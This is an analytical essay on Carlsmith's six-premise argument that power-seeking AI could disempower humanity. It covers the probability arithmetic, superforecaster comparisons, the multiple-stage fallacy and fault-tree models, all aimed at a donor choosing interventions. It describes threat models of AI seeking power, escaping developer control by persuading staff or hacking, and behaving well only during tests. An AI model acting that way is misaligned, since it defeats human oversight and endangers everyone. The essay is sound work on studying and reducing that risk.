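# Choosing which premise to attack when an AI catastrophe needs every premise to hold

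## The six-premise argument and the question of which premise to attack

Arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe often rely on a chain of claims, all of which must be true for the catastrophe to happen as described. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a leading example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). His argument has six premises, which together result in AI systems taking power from humanity, permanently and catastrophically, by 2070. He gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get a risk of about 5%.

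Suppose a donor accepts this argument and has ten million dollars to spend on making the catastrophe less likely. She could pay for research into building AI systems that do not seize power. She could try to change how companies decide whether a system is fit for release, or help governments prepare to regain control after a bad failure. Each project would mainly affect a different premise, and she can't fund them all. She has to decide which premise to attack, meaning which one to try to make less likely to come true.

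### The premises

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. A system is advanced if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It is planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It is strategically aware if that model is good enough for it to work out the effects of gaining or keeping power over people, such as what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, counts as a planner on this definition but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the game.

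Misaligned power-seeking means an AI gaining or keeping power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. This excludes ordinary malfunctions and cases where people use an obedient AI to take power for themselves. Deployment is when a system moves from development and testing into a position of real-world influence. An existential catastrophe, a term Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Human extinction would qualify, and so could a future in which people survive but have no say in anything that matters.

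The chain then runs as follows. By 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not engage in misaligned power-seeking once deployed than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems do seek power in this way and do great harm, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage or more between them.
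5. Some of this power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

The third premise is easy to misread because it is a comparison. It could be false even if safe APS systems were very hard to build, as long as testing exposed unsafe ones so reliably that nobody wanted to deploy them.

### The probabilities

Each of Carlsmith's figures is a conditional probability, meaning the probability that a premise is true given that all the earlier premises are true. He gives the first premise 65%. Given the first, he gives the second 80%, so the chance that both hold is 52%. He gives the third 40%, so the chance that all three hold is 20.8%. The fourth, at 65%, lowers the combined probability to 13.5%. The fifth, at 40%, lowers it to 5.4%, and the sixth, at 95%, lowers it to 5.1%.

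Carlsmith supports some of these numbers more thoroughly than others. He bases the first mostly on his own forecast of AI progress, informed by other Open Philanthropy investigations. His 20% doubt about the second premise comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems will do the valuable work instead. He finds the third hard to think about at all. On the fourth, he expects warning signs and strong commercial and legal reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, but he also expects less careful developers to press ahead. He gives the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, is far short of the end of human control, though he thinks a world that had suffered it would already be in a dire position. He says he has not thought very much about the sixth.

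He treats 5.1% as a rough estimate. Low-end and high-end figures for the premises gave products of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also regards the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. Somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or a system that falls short of the APS definition might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

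In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%, but he left the six figures he had published a year earlier unchanged. Those figures multiply to at most about half the new estimate, and he didn't say in the note announcing the change which premises should be higher. Doubling the probability of the third premise to 80% would account for the difference, and so would doubling that of the fifth. This is awkward for the donor, because the two changes would call for very different spending.

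Carlsmith (2025) later wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the technology that AI companies like Anthropic are building has a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's entire future. He gave no end date and did not tie the figure to the six premises, so it cannot simply replace the 5.1%.

Carlsmith's estimate for the first premise, that APS systems will be feasible before 2070, is probably the most out of date. He invites readers to substitute their own forecast. A reader who now considers the premise certain and keeps Carlsmith's other five estimates gets a 7.9% probability of catastrophe.

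### Why the conditional form matters

Carlsmith makes each of the six premises conditional on the earlier ones. This condition is easy to drop, and dropping it can be harmless or ruinous, depending on what the argument is for. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) labels the premises Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe, and notes that he treats them as unconditional claims.

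The change matters little for Thorstad's purpose, because he is criticizing the argument, and the argument fails if any one of its premises is unsupported. He targets the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the idea that agents with many different goals will pursue power because power helps with nearly all of them. He holds that the leading defences of the thesis do not show that AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. An agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank.

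Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Suppose, for simplicity, that each premise could be true only if all the earlier ones were. The unconditional probability of the fourth premise would then be 13.5%, well below Carlsmith's 65%, because it would include the doubts about the first three. A reader who estimated all six premises unconditionally and multiplied the results would compute 65% × 52% × 20.8% × 13.5% × 5.4% × 5.1%, or about 0.003%, which is nearly two thousand times too low. This product would count doubt about whether APS systems are feasible six times.

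The donor can make the same mistake when she estimates what her money would do. Preparing to recover from a major AI failure helps only if such a failure happens, so it lowers the 40% assigned to the fifth premise. Cutting that figure to 30% would reduce today's estimate of the risk of disempowerment by about 1.4 percentage points, not ten, because the 40% assumes that the first four premises hold, and no one yet knows whether they will.

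Thorstad also attacks premises in a different sense from the donor's. If he is right, the risk was always lower than Carlsmith thought, but the donor needs a premise that her spending can make less likely. His criticism still matters to her because it affects the estimates she should start with. By his account, the instrumental convergence thesis supports both Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, so if he persuades her, she should lower both probabilities.

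### How other forecasters fill in the same chain

Carlsmith's numbers are one person's estimates. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked a group of its superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting events, to assess the same premises. Open Philanthropy funded the work. The superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023. The table compares these medians with Carlsmith's own estimates and gives the running products for both.

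| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Chain holds this far | Superforecasters, May 2023 | Chain holds this far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 58% | 41.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

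The superforecasters are more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises taken together. They think it twice as likely that dangerous systems will become feasible, wanted and much easier to build than safe ones. But they are far less worried about what would happen after that. Their probabilities for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%, while his multiply to about 25%.

The superforecasters gave a 1% probability that all six premises are true, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap doesn't necessarily reflect an error, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three forecasters consider two premises. One answers 10% and 90%, another 90% and 10%, and the third 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%, but the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with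 a median of 9%. Failure to think conditionally may also contribute to the gap. The survey raised this concern when it asked forecasters whether their multiplied answer differed from the one they would have given directly.

In response to a separate set of questions, the group gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying these gives a 2.4% chance of catastrophe, but over a much longer period and with a different definition of the technology than in the earlier estimates.

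Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat, but he found little in the written reviews to change his mind, and he was unsure how much to defer to forecasters on such distant questions, where their track record is less proven. He saw even less reason to defer on the sixth premise, since whether human disempowerment would be a catastrophe is largely a question of ethics. The donor cannot settle the dispute either, but she can see why it matters to her choice. By Carlsmith's figures, the fifth premise has close to an even chance of holding, while by the forecasters' figures that chance is already only one in twenty.

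### From a forecast to a target

Carlsmith did not write his report to help anyone choose which premise to attack. He states near the start that he is not addressing which interventions are available to lower the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, and he closes by calling what to do about the risk "a further question". Other people added the step of using the six premises to pick targets. When he took up the practical question in a later series of essays, he used different headings. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he describes his subjects as safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint, meaning ways of slowing or halting the development of the most advanced systems.

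So the donor is using the chain for a purpose it was not built for. Carlsmith chose the premises because they split his uncertainty into pieces that felt roughly right to him, and those pieces need not match anything a donor can fund. He could also have chosen a different number of premises. In an appendix he reduces the argument to three, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again gets about 5%.

Cheapest-link targeting is one rule for choosing which premise to attack. The risk is the product of the premises' conditional probabilities, so cutting any one of them by a quarter cuts the total by a quarter, from 5.1% to 3.9%, as long as the others don't change. The donor should therefore spend where a given proportional cut costs least, however likely or unlikely the premise seems.

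## How much a cut to one premise lowers the total risk

Call the total risk R and the conditional probabilities of the six premises p₁ to p₆, so that

R = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

Suppose a project removes a share f of the third probability and leaves the other five as they were. The third probability becomes (1 − f)p₃, and the risk becomes

p₁ × p₂ × (1 − f)p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆ = (1 − f)R.

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the project would have multiplied the total risk by the same factor, (1 − f), if it had acted on any other premise. The share of the risk that disappears depends only on f, not on p₃, so it doesn't matter whether the premise started at 95% or 5%.

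Carlsmith's six figures multiply to 5.14%. The second decimal has no value as a forecast, but it makes the arithmetic easier to check. Halving the probability of any one premise halves the total risk to 2.57%, whether it is the first (from 65% to 32.5%) or the sixth (from 95% to 47.5%). On these figures, about 514 of 10,000 possible futures would meet all six premises and end in catastrophe. Halving any one premise would remove half of those, leaving 257.

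This rule covers only how much a cut lowers the total risk, not how hard the cut is to make. Halving the probability of a nearly certain premise may well be impossible with any amount of resources.

### Fractions and percentage points

People usually describe changes in probability in percentage points. They might guess that a research programme could bring alignment difficulty down from 40% to 30%, or that regulation could bring the incentive premise down from 80% to 70%. Both are cuts of ten points, but the first lowers its premise's probability by a quarter, which leaves a total risk of 3.85%, and the second lowers it by an eighth, which leaves 4.50%.

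| Premise | Probability | Risk after halving it | Ten points as a fractional cut | Risk after a ten-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | 65% | 2.57% | 15.4% | 4.35% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 2.57% | 12.5% | 4.50% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 2.57% | 25% | 3.85% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 2.57% | 15.4% | 4.35% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 2.57% | 25% | 3.85% |
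| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 2.57% | 10.5% | 4.60% |

The last column follows from the derivative of R, the rate at which the risk changes as one probability changes and the rest stay fixed. For any premise with probability p, that rate is R/p, the product of the other five probabilities. For alignment difficulty it is 5.14% divided by 40%, or about 0.128, so each percentage point cut from that premise's probability lowers the total risk by about 0.128 points. For the incentive premise the rate is 0.064. The least likely premise always has the highest rate because p is in the denominator. Comparing premises point for point therefore favours the least likely one, regardless of what a project could do about it.

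The effect is much larger with the superforecasters' medians, which are 5% for disempowerment and 90% for strong incentives. Cutting the first by a point lowers the risk eighteen times as much as cutting the second by a point. But going from 5% to 4% means preventing one in five of the disempowerments that would otherwise have followed a major failure, while going from 90% to 89% means removing the incentives in only one in ninety of the cases where they would otherwise have been strong. If the donor estimates the cost of each change separately, she will make the same choice whether she measures the changes in points or fractions, but she may choose wrongly if she assumes that a point costs the same for both premises.

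She also has to measure each cut as a share of the probability that the premise is true, since that is the number in the product. In an appendix, Carlsmith restates his argument in positive form, listing the ways things could turn out fine. There he puts the chance that strong incentives are absent at 20% and the chance that alignment isn't much harder at 60%. Adding ten points raises the first number by half and the second by only a sixth. Yet the second change lowers the total risk twice as much, because it cuts its premise's probability by a quarter, from 40% to 30%, while the first cuts its premise's by an eighth, from 80% to 70%.

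### Cuts at more than one premise

If one project halves the probability of the alignment difficulty premise and another halves that of the disempowerment premise, the total risk falls by 75%, from 5.14% to 1.28%. In general, cutting two premises by fractions f and g reduces a total risk of R to (1 − f)(1 − g)R. For small cuts, the combined reduction is close to their sum, so two cuts of 5% lower the risk by 9.75%.

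The first halving removes 2.57 points of risk, but the second removes only 1.28. This matters to a donor who expects other people to fund work on the same problem. If a government is about to halve alignment difficulty, her own project on disempowerment will prevent half as much expected harm as it would have otherwise. The government's success would reduce the benefit of every other project on the list by the same factor, whichever premise it targets, so she has a reason to spend less on AI risk overall but not to switch premises.

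Halving the probability of two different premises cuts the total risk to a quarter, and so does halving the probability of one premise twice. If spreading money across premises is a good idea, it is because the second halving of a premise usually costs more than the first, so a cheaper halving is available at another premise.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers who assess power stations and aircraft use several "importance measures" to decide which component to improve. Two of the standard measures correspond closely to the choice between measuring a cut in points and measuring it as a fraction.

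Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of system failure changes as one component's failure probability changes. Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability, given that the system has failed, that the component was part of a combination of failures sufficient to cause the system failure. It measures how much of the risk involves that component.

Suppose a cooling system fails only if both its pumps fail. The main pump has a 2% chance of failing and the backup has a 10% chance, independently, so the chance of losing cooling is 0.2%. The Birnbaum importance of the main pump is 0.10 and that of the backup is 0.02. Cutting the main pump's chance of failure by one percentage point therefore lowers the total risk five times as much as the same cut to the backup's, even though the main pump is already more reliable. Both pumps have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, because every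 loss of cooling involves both failures, so that measure doesn't distinguish between them.

Carlsmith's chain has the same form, which engineers call an AND condition. Each premise has a Birnbaum importance of R/p, as in the table above, and a Fussell-Vesely importance of 1, so the same fractional cut to any of the six lowers the total risk equally. Engineers often assume that components fail independently, while Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, but the formulas still apply if changing one conditional probability doesn't change the others. The Fussell-Vesely measure becomes useful for ranking components when a system can fail in several ways, since a component may contribute to only some of them.

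### Merging and splitting premises

A rule for choosing which premise to attack shouldn't depend on how Carlsmith divided his argument into premises. His three-premise version is a convenient way to test this. Its premises have probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.55%, and the last one covers everything from power-seeking to catastrophe.

The two versions don't match exactly. In the longer one, the last three premises multiply to 24.7%, compared with 20% in the shorter one. The shorter version's 35% for alignment difficulty is also not conditional on strong incentives, so it includes some cases that the longer version leaves out.

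Suppose a project cuts the disempowerment premise by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. In the long version, the product of the last three premises falls by a quarter, and so does the total. In the short version, the same project lowers the final premise from 20% to 15%, and the total again falls by a quarter, to 3.41%. Likewise, if somebody divided the power-seeking premise into two steps, at 80% and about 81%, halving either step would halve the original 65%.

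Percentage points fail this test because the same project is worth ten points on the long list and five on the short one. The ranking by R/p also changes, although the lists differ only in how many premises they divide the argument into. On the long list, alignment difficulty and disempowerment tie at 0.128. On the short list, alignment difficulty scores 0.13 and the merged final premise scores 0.23, which makes the later stages of the argument look 75% more valuable per point than alignment.

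### When the probabilities are uncertain

The donor doesn't know the true value of any of these probabilities. This doesn't affect her ranking if the share f that a project removes from a premise's probability doesn't depend on the true values. Every possible value of R is then multiplied by (1 − f), so the average is too.

The health economist Bates estimated the total risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. Bates asked 42 people from online communities concerned with AI risk to fill in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. This version took the invention of AGI as given, dropped the 2070 deadline, and added a premise to exclude cases in which people deliberately give an AI a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, or 29.6% among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert.

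Bates then replaced the average answers with random draws. The method picks one person's answer at random for each premise, multiplies the answers together, and repeats this thousands of times. It comes from work by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no alien civilisations. Most of the products are low, because a single low answer makes the product low and no high answer can offset it. For example, four premises at 60% and one at 5% give 0.65%, and adding a sixth at 100% leaves the product at 0.65%. Bates concluded that the risk was more likely than not to be below 3%, with a best estimate of 1.6%.

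Most of the drop from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from a change in the kind of average. The 1.6% is a geometric mean (strictly, of the odds), which very low values pull down sharply. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is about 1%, while their ordinary mean is about 5%. The ordinary mean of Bates's simulated products is just under 10%, which is the overall chance of catastrophe if each product is an equally likely value of the risk.

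Mixing different people's answers also lowers the result. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the geometric mean was still only about 2.3%, but the ordinary mean was about 17%. Suppose one respondent gives every premise 20% and another gives every premise 90%. Their totals are close to zero and 53%, which average about 27%. Drawing each answer at random from one or the other gives an average of only 2.8%, because nearly every draw combines answers from both. If the two disagree because they understand AI differently, one of them is probably right about most of the premises, and the mixtures describe views that neither holds.

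The donor can choose a target without settling this, because halving a premise halves each of the thousands of products and the respondents' own totals too. But this requires f to be the same throughout, and it may not be. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, an average of 10%. A project that halves one premise in the low-risk case and achieves nothing in the high-risk case lowers the average to 9.75%, a cut of 2.5%. A project that works only in the high-risk case lowers it to 5.25%, a cut of 47.5%. The two projects have the same average f, but the cut in the average risk is the average of f weighted by R, so the donor should care most about how a project would perform if the pessimists are right.

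Bates draws a different lesson, that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* identifies whether alignment will prove easy as the best early clue. In the survey, self-described experts also put disempowerment much higher than the whole group did, at 75.9% compared with 57.0%. These are good reasons to study a premise, but not to think that money would do more to lower its probability.

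### The multiple-stage fallacy

Bates thinks people overestimate the risk because they reason badly about long chains. But a better-known objection to long chains is that breaking an event into many stages tends to make it look far less likely than it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about AI risk for decades, argues this and calls it the multiple-stage fallacy.

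His main example is Nate Silver, the election forecaster, who gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016) explains that Silver counted six stages Trump had to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages has shown that the doubts about him were misplaced, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. If Trump's chances at the six stages had been 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, his overall chance would have been about 14%.

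Yudkowsky finds three faults in this kind of estimate. First, people use unconditional probabilities, or try to use conditional ones but adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than experiencing it would. Second, they overlook other routes to the same outcome. Third, they are reluctant to give any stage a probability near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages. Ten stages at 80% multiply to 11%, while ten at 98% multiply to 82%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* also points out that small errors compound. If six probabilities are each a tenth too low, their product is 47% too low.

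Carlsmith knew of the objection and named both the failure to adjust and the effect of the number of premises as possible biases in his estimate. He wrote the three-premise version partly to check for these biases, but he didn't put much weight on the result because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

Everyone in this dispute accepts the theorem that the probability of a chain is the product of its conditional probabilities. They disagree about whether people who reason this way get better or worse answers than they would by guessing the total directly. The blogger Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk 2016), after Yudkowsky had called one of his earlier posts an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The earlier post estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later,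 would work for him.

Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as stated in a footnote, and that he knew of no alternative route likely enough to matter. He conceded that adjusting fully to imagined events is hard, and that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" failures that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He still thought that working through the steps was better than guessing. His best evidence came from business, where people routinely estimate what share of potential customers will buy by multiplying the rates at each step. He said these estimates do much better than guesses at the overall rate, though he gave no figures, and he asked readers for more examples of the method succeeding or failing.

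People are also said to make the opposite error of not multiplying the probabilities in a chain at all, and Van Gelder uses Yudkowsky's argument to help explain why. Carlsmith makes the related point that squeezing an argument into one or two premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that some other method is better.

The same argument has since come up over a newer estimate. In *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. He put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%, on the basis of five ways in which humanity might escape:

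- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe enough
- failing that, a 70% chance that better alignment methods do
- failing that, a 60% chance that people see a near miss and shut the systems down
- failing that, a 20% chance that the AI is unable to defeat humanity

The chances of failure at each stage are 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He had anticipated the charge of committing the fallacy, and wrote that he was explicitly conditioning on the failure of the earlier stages. He saw no reason to think that an AI that had got past some stages was nearly certain to get past the rest, as Trump had been.

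Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that calling the estimates conditional doesn't make them so. Some of the review's reasons for optimism at the third stage rely on methods, such as shaping an AI's drives by rewarding good behaviour, that must already have failed at the second. He also questioned why the two stages are separate, and suggested combining them into one with a 91% chance of success. This wouldn't change the total, because two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, but it shows that two modest-looking estimates of 70% together amount to a strong claim about an unsolved problem. Someone who estimated the combined stage directly might say 80%, and then the total would be 5.8%. I think Harms has the stronger argument, because the 2.6% depends heavily on two estimates whose evidence overlaps.

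Suppose the donor accepts the objection in full and raises Carlsmith's product from about 5% to 25%. Every project that lowers it is now worth five times as much to her. Work on AI risk might now be a better use of her money than pandemic preparedness, which it wasn't before, and ten million dollars might look like far too little. How much to spend on the whole problem depends directly on R. The exact figure may matter less than one would expect from the argument over it, since Bates thinks that most projects worth funding before the drop to 1.6% are still worth funding after it.

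The ranking of premises doesn't depend on the total risk, R. Suppose five million dollars would cut alignment difficulty by 10%, and four million would cut disempowerment by 4%. If R is 5%, these projects remove 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points of risk. If R is 25%, they remove 2.5 and 1. In both cases the first project does twice as much per dollar, because each million buys a 2% cut rather than 1%. The ranking also stays the same if a sceptic adds more premises, as long as they don't change the percentage by which each existing project cuts the risk.

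The donor can still commit the fallacy when she estimates f. Suppose she records a project's effect as "from 40% to 30%" and then decides that the premise should have been 80%. She has to work out whether the project would now take it to 70%, a cut of 12.5%, or to 60%, a cut of 25%, so she should ask for estimates as fractions from the start. She should also make them conditional, which is as hard for effects as it is for probabilities. For example, a plan for regaining control of AI systems would have to work in a world that had already deployed dangerous systems, ignored the warning signs and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. That world's governments may be much less capable of carrying out the plan than today's, so someone picturing today's governments might overestimate its effect.

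## From premises to actions that could lower them

The donor can pay a team of researchers, equip a testing laboratory or hire lawyers to draft a bill, but she can't directly buy a 10% cut in the probability of the disempowerment premise. She has to work out which premises each action would affect. Carlsmith's premises don't include this information, because they describe how the world might be by 2070, not who could change it.

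To get from a premise to something she can fund, she should first ask what would have to be different for the premise to be false, given that the earlier ones are true. Then she should ask who could make that difference, and finally what they would have to do. If she instead starts from the projects she already likes and asks which premise each would make less likely, she will probably find a premise for every project.

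| Premise | What would make it false | Who could bring that about | Example of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible | Nobody can build APS systems affordably by 2070 | Governments, chip makers, AI companies | Restrict the chips that train the largest models |
| 2. Strong incentives | Narrow systems do the valuable work, or APS systems cost their owners more than they earn | Customers, legislatures, insurers | Fund narrow tools for science and business |
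| 3. Alignment difficulty | Safe APS systems are nearly as easy to build as unsafe ones that look attractive | Alignment researchers, testers, buyers | Pay for alignment research and independent testing |
| 4. High-impact failures | Developers keep unsafe systems out of use, or people stop each failure while it is small | Company boards, regulators, security teams | Require approval before release |
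| 5. Disempowerment | People regain control after failures that have already done great harm | Governments, operators of power grids and data centres | Rehearse shutdowns and keep essential services able to run without AI |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | A future under AI control is still a good one | Developers who shape the systems' values | Train systems to treat people well even if they end up in control |

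Some ways of making a premise false wouldn't make people safer. If APS systems became feasible in 2071 instead of 2069, the first premise would be false and Carlsmith's product would be zero, but the catastrophe might still arrive later. The fourth premise would be false if AI systems did $900 billion of damage, just short of his rough threshold. A nuclear war could make the second premise false by removing the incentives to build APS systems. The donor therefore has to check that each change she writes down would leave people safer.

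Each probability also has a part that no action could remove. Suppose that in a quarter of the cases behind Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment, the AI systems are so capable that no preparation would make any difference. Even perfect preparation could then lower the probability only to 10%, a 75% cut. The limit is probably tighter for the sixth premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because a donor who paid to change people's beliefs about it wouldn't change whether it is true.

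### Lowering the third premise

The third premise compares two amounts of effort. A is the effort, in money, time and talent, needed to build an APS system that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways on any input it would meet once deployed. M is the effort needed to build one that would, but that still looks attractive to deploy. The premise holds if A is much larger than M. It gives no figure for "much", so this example assumes that A must be at least three times M.

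The most obvious approach is to reduce A by making aligned systems easier to build. Carlsmith groups the methods under controlling a system's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. Controlling circumstances works because the premise covers only the inputs that a system would meet in use. A company that lets a system plan factory schedules, with no internet connection, has fewer inputs to worry about than one that lets it run the whole business. Judging how well any of these methods works requires evidence on alignment, but comparing A with M already rules out some research as a way to make this premise less likely. A technique that makes every kind of AI system easier to build reduces both A and M and may leave their ratio unchanged.

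Some safety research could even push the ratio the wrong way. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model by asking people which of two outputs they prefer and adjusting the model towards the preferred one. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that this may make models easier to use but doubt that it offers a path to preventing catastrophe. If they are right, RLHF could lower M by making a misaligned system more pleasant to deal with, and so more attractive to deploy, without making it safe.

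The donor could instead try to raise M by making misaligned systems less attractive to the people who would deploy them. One way is to make companies pay for the harm their systems do. Suppose a system would earn a company $10 billion but has a 3% chance of doing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $15 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would expect to lose money by deploying the system. But a company worth $100 billion can't pay more than that, so it would expect to pay only $3 billion, and the system would remain attractive. Such a law would therefore work better with compulsory insurance, or with rules on release that don't rely on payment after the harm is done.

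Testing raises M in a different way, by exposing systems that only looked attractive. Suppose a safe system takes five units of effort and an unsafe but attractive one takes one. If a new test catches 80% of unsafe systems, and a developer whose system fails has to start again, getting an unsafe system through will take five attempts on average. M then rises from one to five, and the ratio falls from 5 to 1. If the test caught only half, the ratio would be 2.5.

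Tests also make mistakes about safe systems. If this one wrongly rejected half of them, A would double to ten and the ratio would be 2 instead of 1. In general, a test that catches a share d of unsafe systems and rejects a share a of safe ones changes the ratio from A/M to

(A/M) × (1 − d)/(1 − a).

All of this assumes developers start again after a failure. A developer that keeps adjusting the same system until it passes may need much less effort and may end up with a system that behaves well only during tests.

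A large fall in the ratio doesn't necessarily cut the premise's probability by the same fraction. Suppose the donor thinks ten values of the ratio are equally likely, and four of them, 4, 5, 8 and 30, are above the threshold of three, which gives the premise its 40% probability. A research programme that halves the ratio brings the 4 and the 5 below the threshold, so the probability falls to 20%. Halving the ratio again brings the 8 below the threshold and leaves 10%. A third halving leaves the probability at 10%, because the 30 has fallen only to 3.75. If all four values had been above 6, the first halving would have left the probability at 40%. When an adviser tells the donor that a programme will make alignment twice as easy, she needs to ask how likely that is to bring the ratio below the threshold.

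### When one action affects several premises

Testing before release belongs under the third premise, because it exposes misaligned systems, and under the fourth, because it keeps some of them out of use. This makes it easy to count the same benefit twice.

One adviser tells the donor that a law requiring independent tests would cut the probability of the third premise by 20%, and another says it would cut that of the fourth by 20%. If these effects are separate, together they cut the probability of catastrophe by 36%. Among the 10,000 possible futures used earlier, the number that end in catastrophe would fall from 514 to 329. But both advisers may be thinking of the same event, in which a system fails its test and the company shelves it. In that case the law cuts the probability of catastrophe by only 20%, and 411 of the futures still end in catastrophe.

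The donor can avoid the error by going through the premises in order and crediting each averted catastrophe to the first premise that the action makes false. At the fourth premise, she considers only the futures in which the third is still true despite the law. The law might help there too, for example if testers recommend limiting the access of systems that passed. If those limits avert a tenth of the remaining catastrophes, the total cut is 28%, since 0.8 × 0.9 is 0.72.

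She should include harmful effects in the same way. Customers might trust APS systems more once a public body had tested them, which would strengthen the incentives to build them. If that raised the second premise from 80% to 84%, the total cut would shrink from 28% to about 24%.

Cappelen and colleagues illustrate the same point with a castaway on a desert island. Two companies might each send a boat, and the castaway can board only one. If both boats arrive, either company could claim the rescue, but the second boat adds to the chance of rescue only in cases where the first doesn't come. If each boat has an independent 50% chance of arriving, the castaway's chance of rescue is 75%, not the 100% that adding the two chances would give.

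As a check, the donor could ask someone who hasn't seen the separate estimates how many of the 514 catastrophes the law would avert in all. If the answer is far from the product of her cuts, one of them has probably miscounted.

### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Risk analysts have drawn more detailed diagrams than Carlsmith's chain, partly to show where people could intervene. A fault tree starts from a disaster and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, like Carlsmith's six premises, while an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. The analyst can then identify the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that would cause the disaster.

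An action has less effect when it blocks only one of the routes through an OR gate. Suppose an AI system could escape its developer's control either by persuading an employee or by hacking, with independent chances of 30% each. The chance of escape is then 51%. Making hacking impossible lowers it to 30%, a cut of about 41%. In an AND chain, making any one event impossible would remove the whole risk.

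Barrett and Baum used this approach for artificial superintelligence in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016). Their model, ASI-PATH, combines a fault tree with an influence diagram, a tool from business and government decision-making that shows how some events affect others. Some nodes in the diagram represent events that depend on factors outside the model. Interventions are represented by decision nodes, which stand for choices the model is meant to inform. Arrows connect each choice to the events it would influence, a link that Carlsmith's premises lack.

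Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy later used the fault tree to analyze a disagreement between Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose writing did much to make superintelligence a public worry, and Ben Goertzel, a more optimistic AI researcher. This is a sensible use of a fault tree because two people who disagree about the total risk can find out which events they disagree about. A donor can then see whether her choice of project depends on who is right about those events.

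But a decision node shows only that somebody has a choice. To compare two nodes, the donor also needs to know how much acting on each would change the events below it and how much that would cost. This information is often missing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk often identify the actors, capabilities and pathways involved, but that people would still struggle to use them directly to rank mitigations or compare policies.

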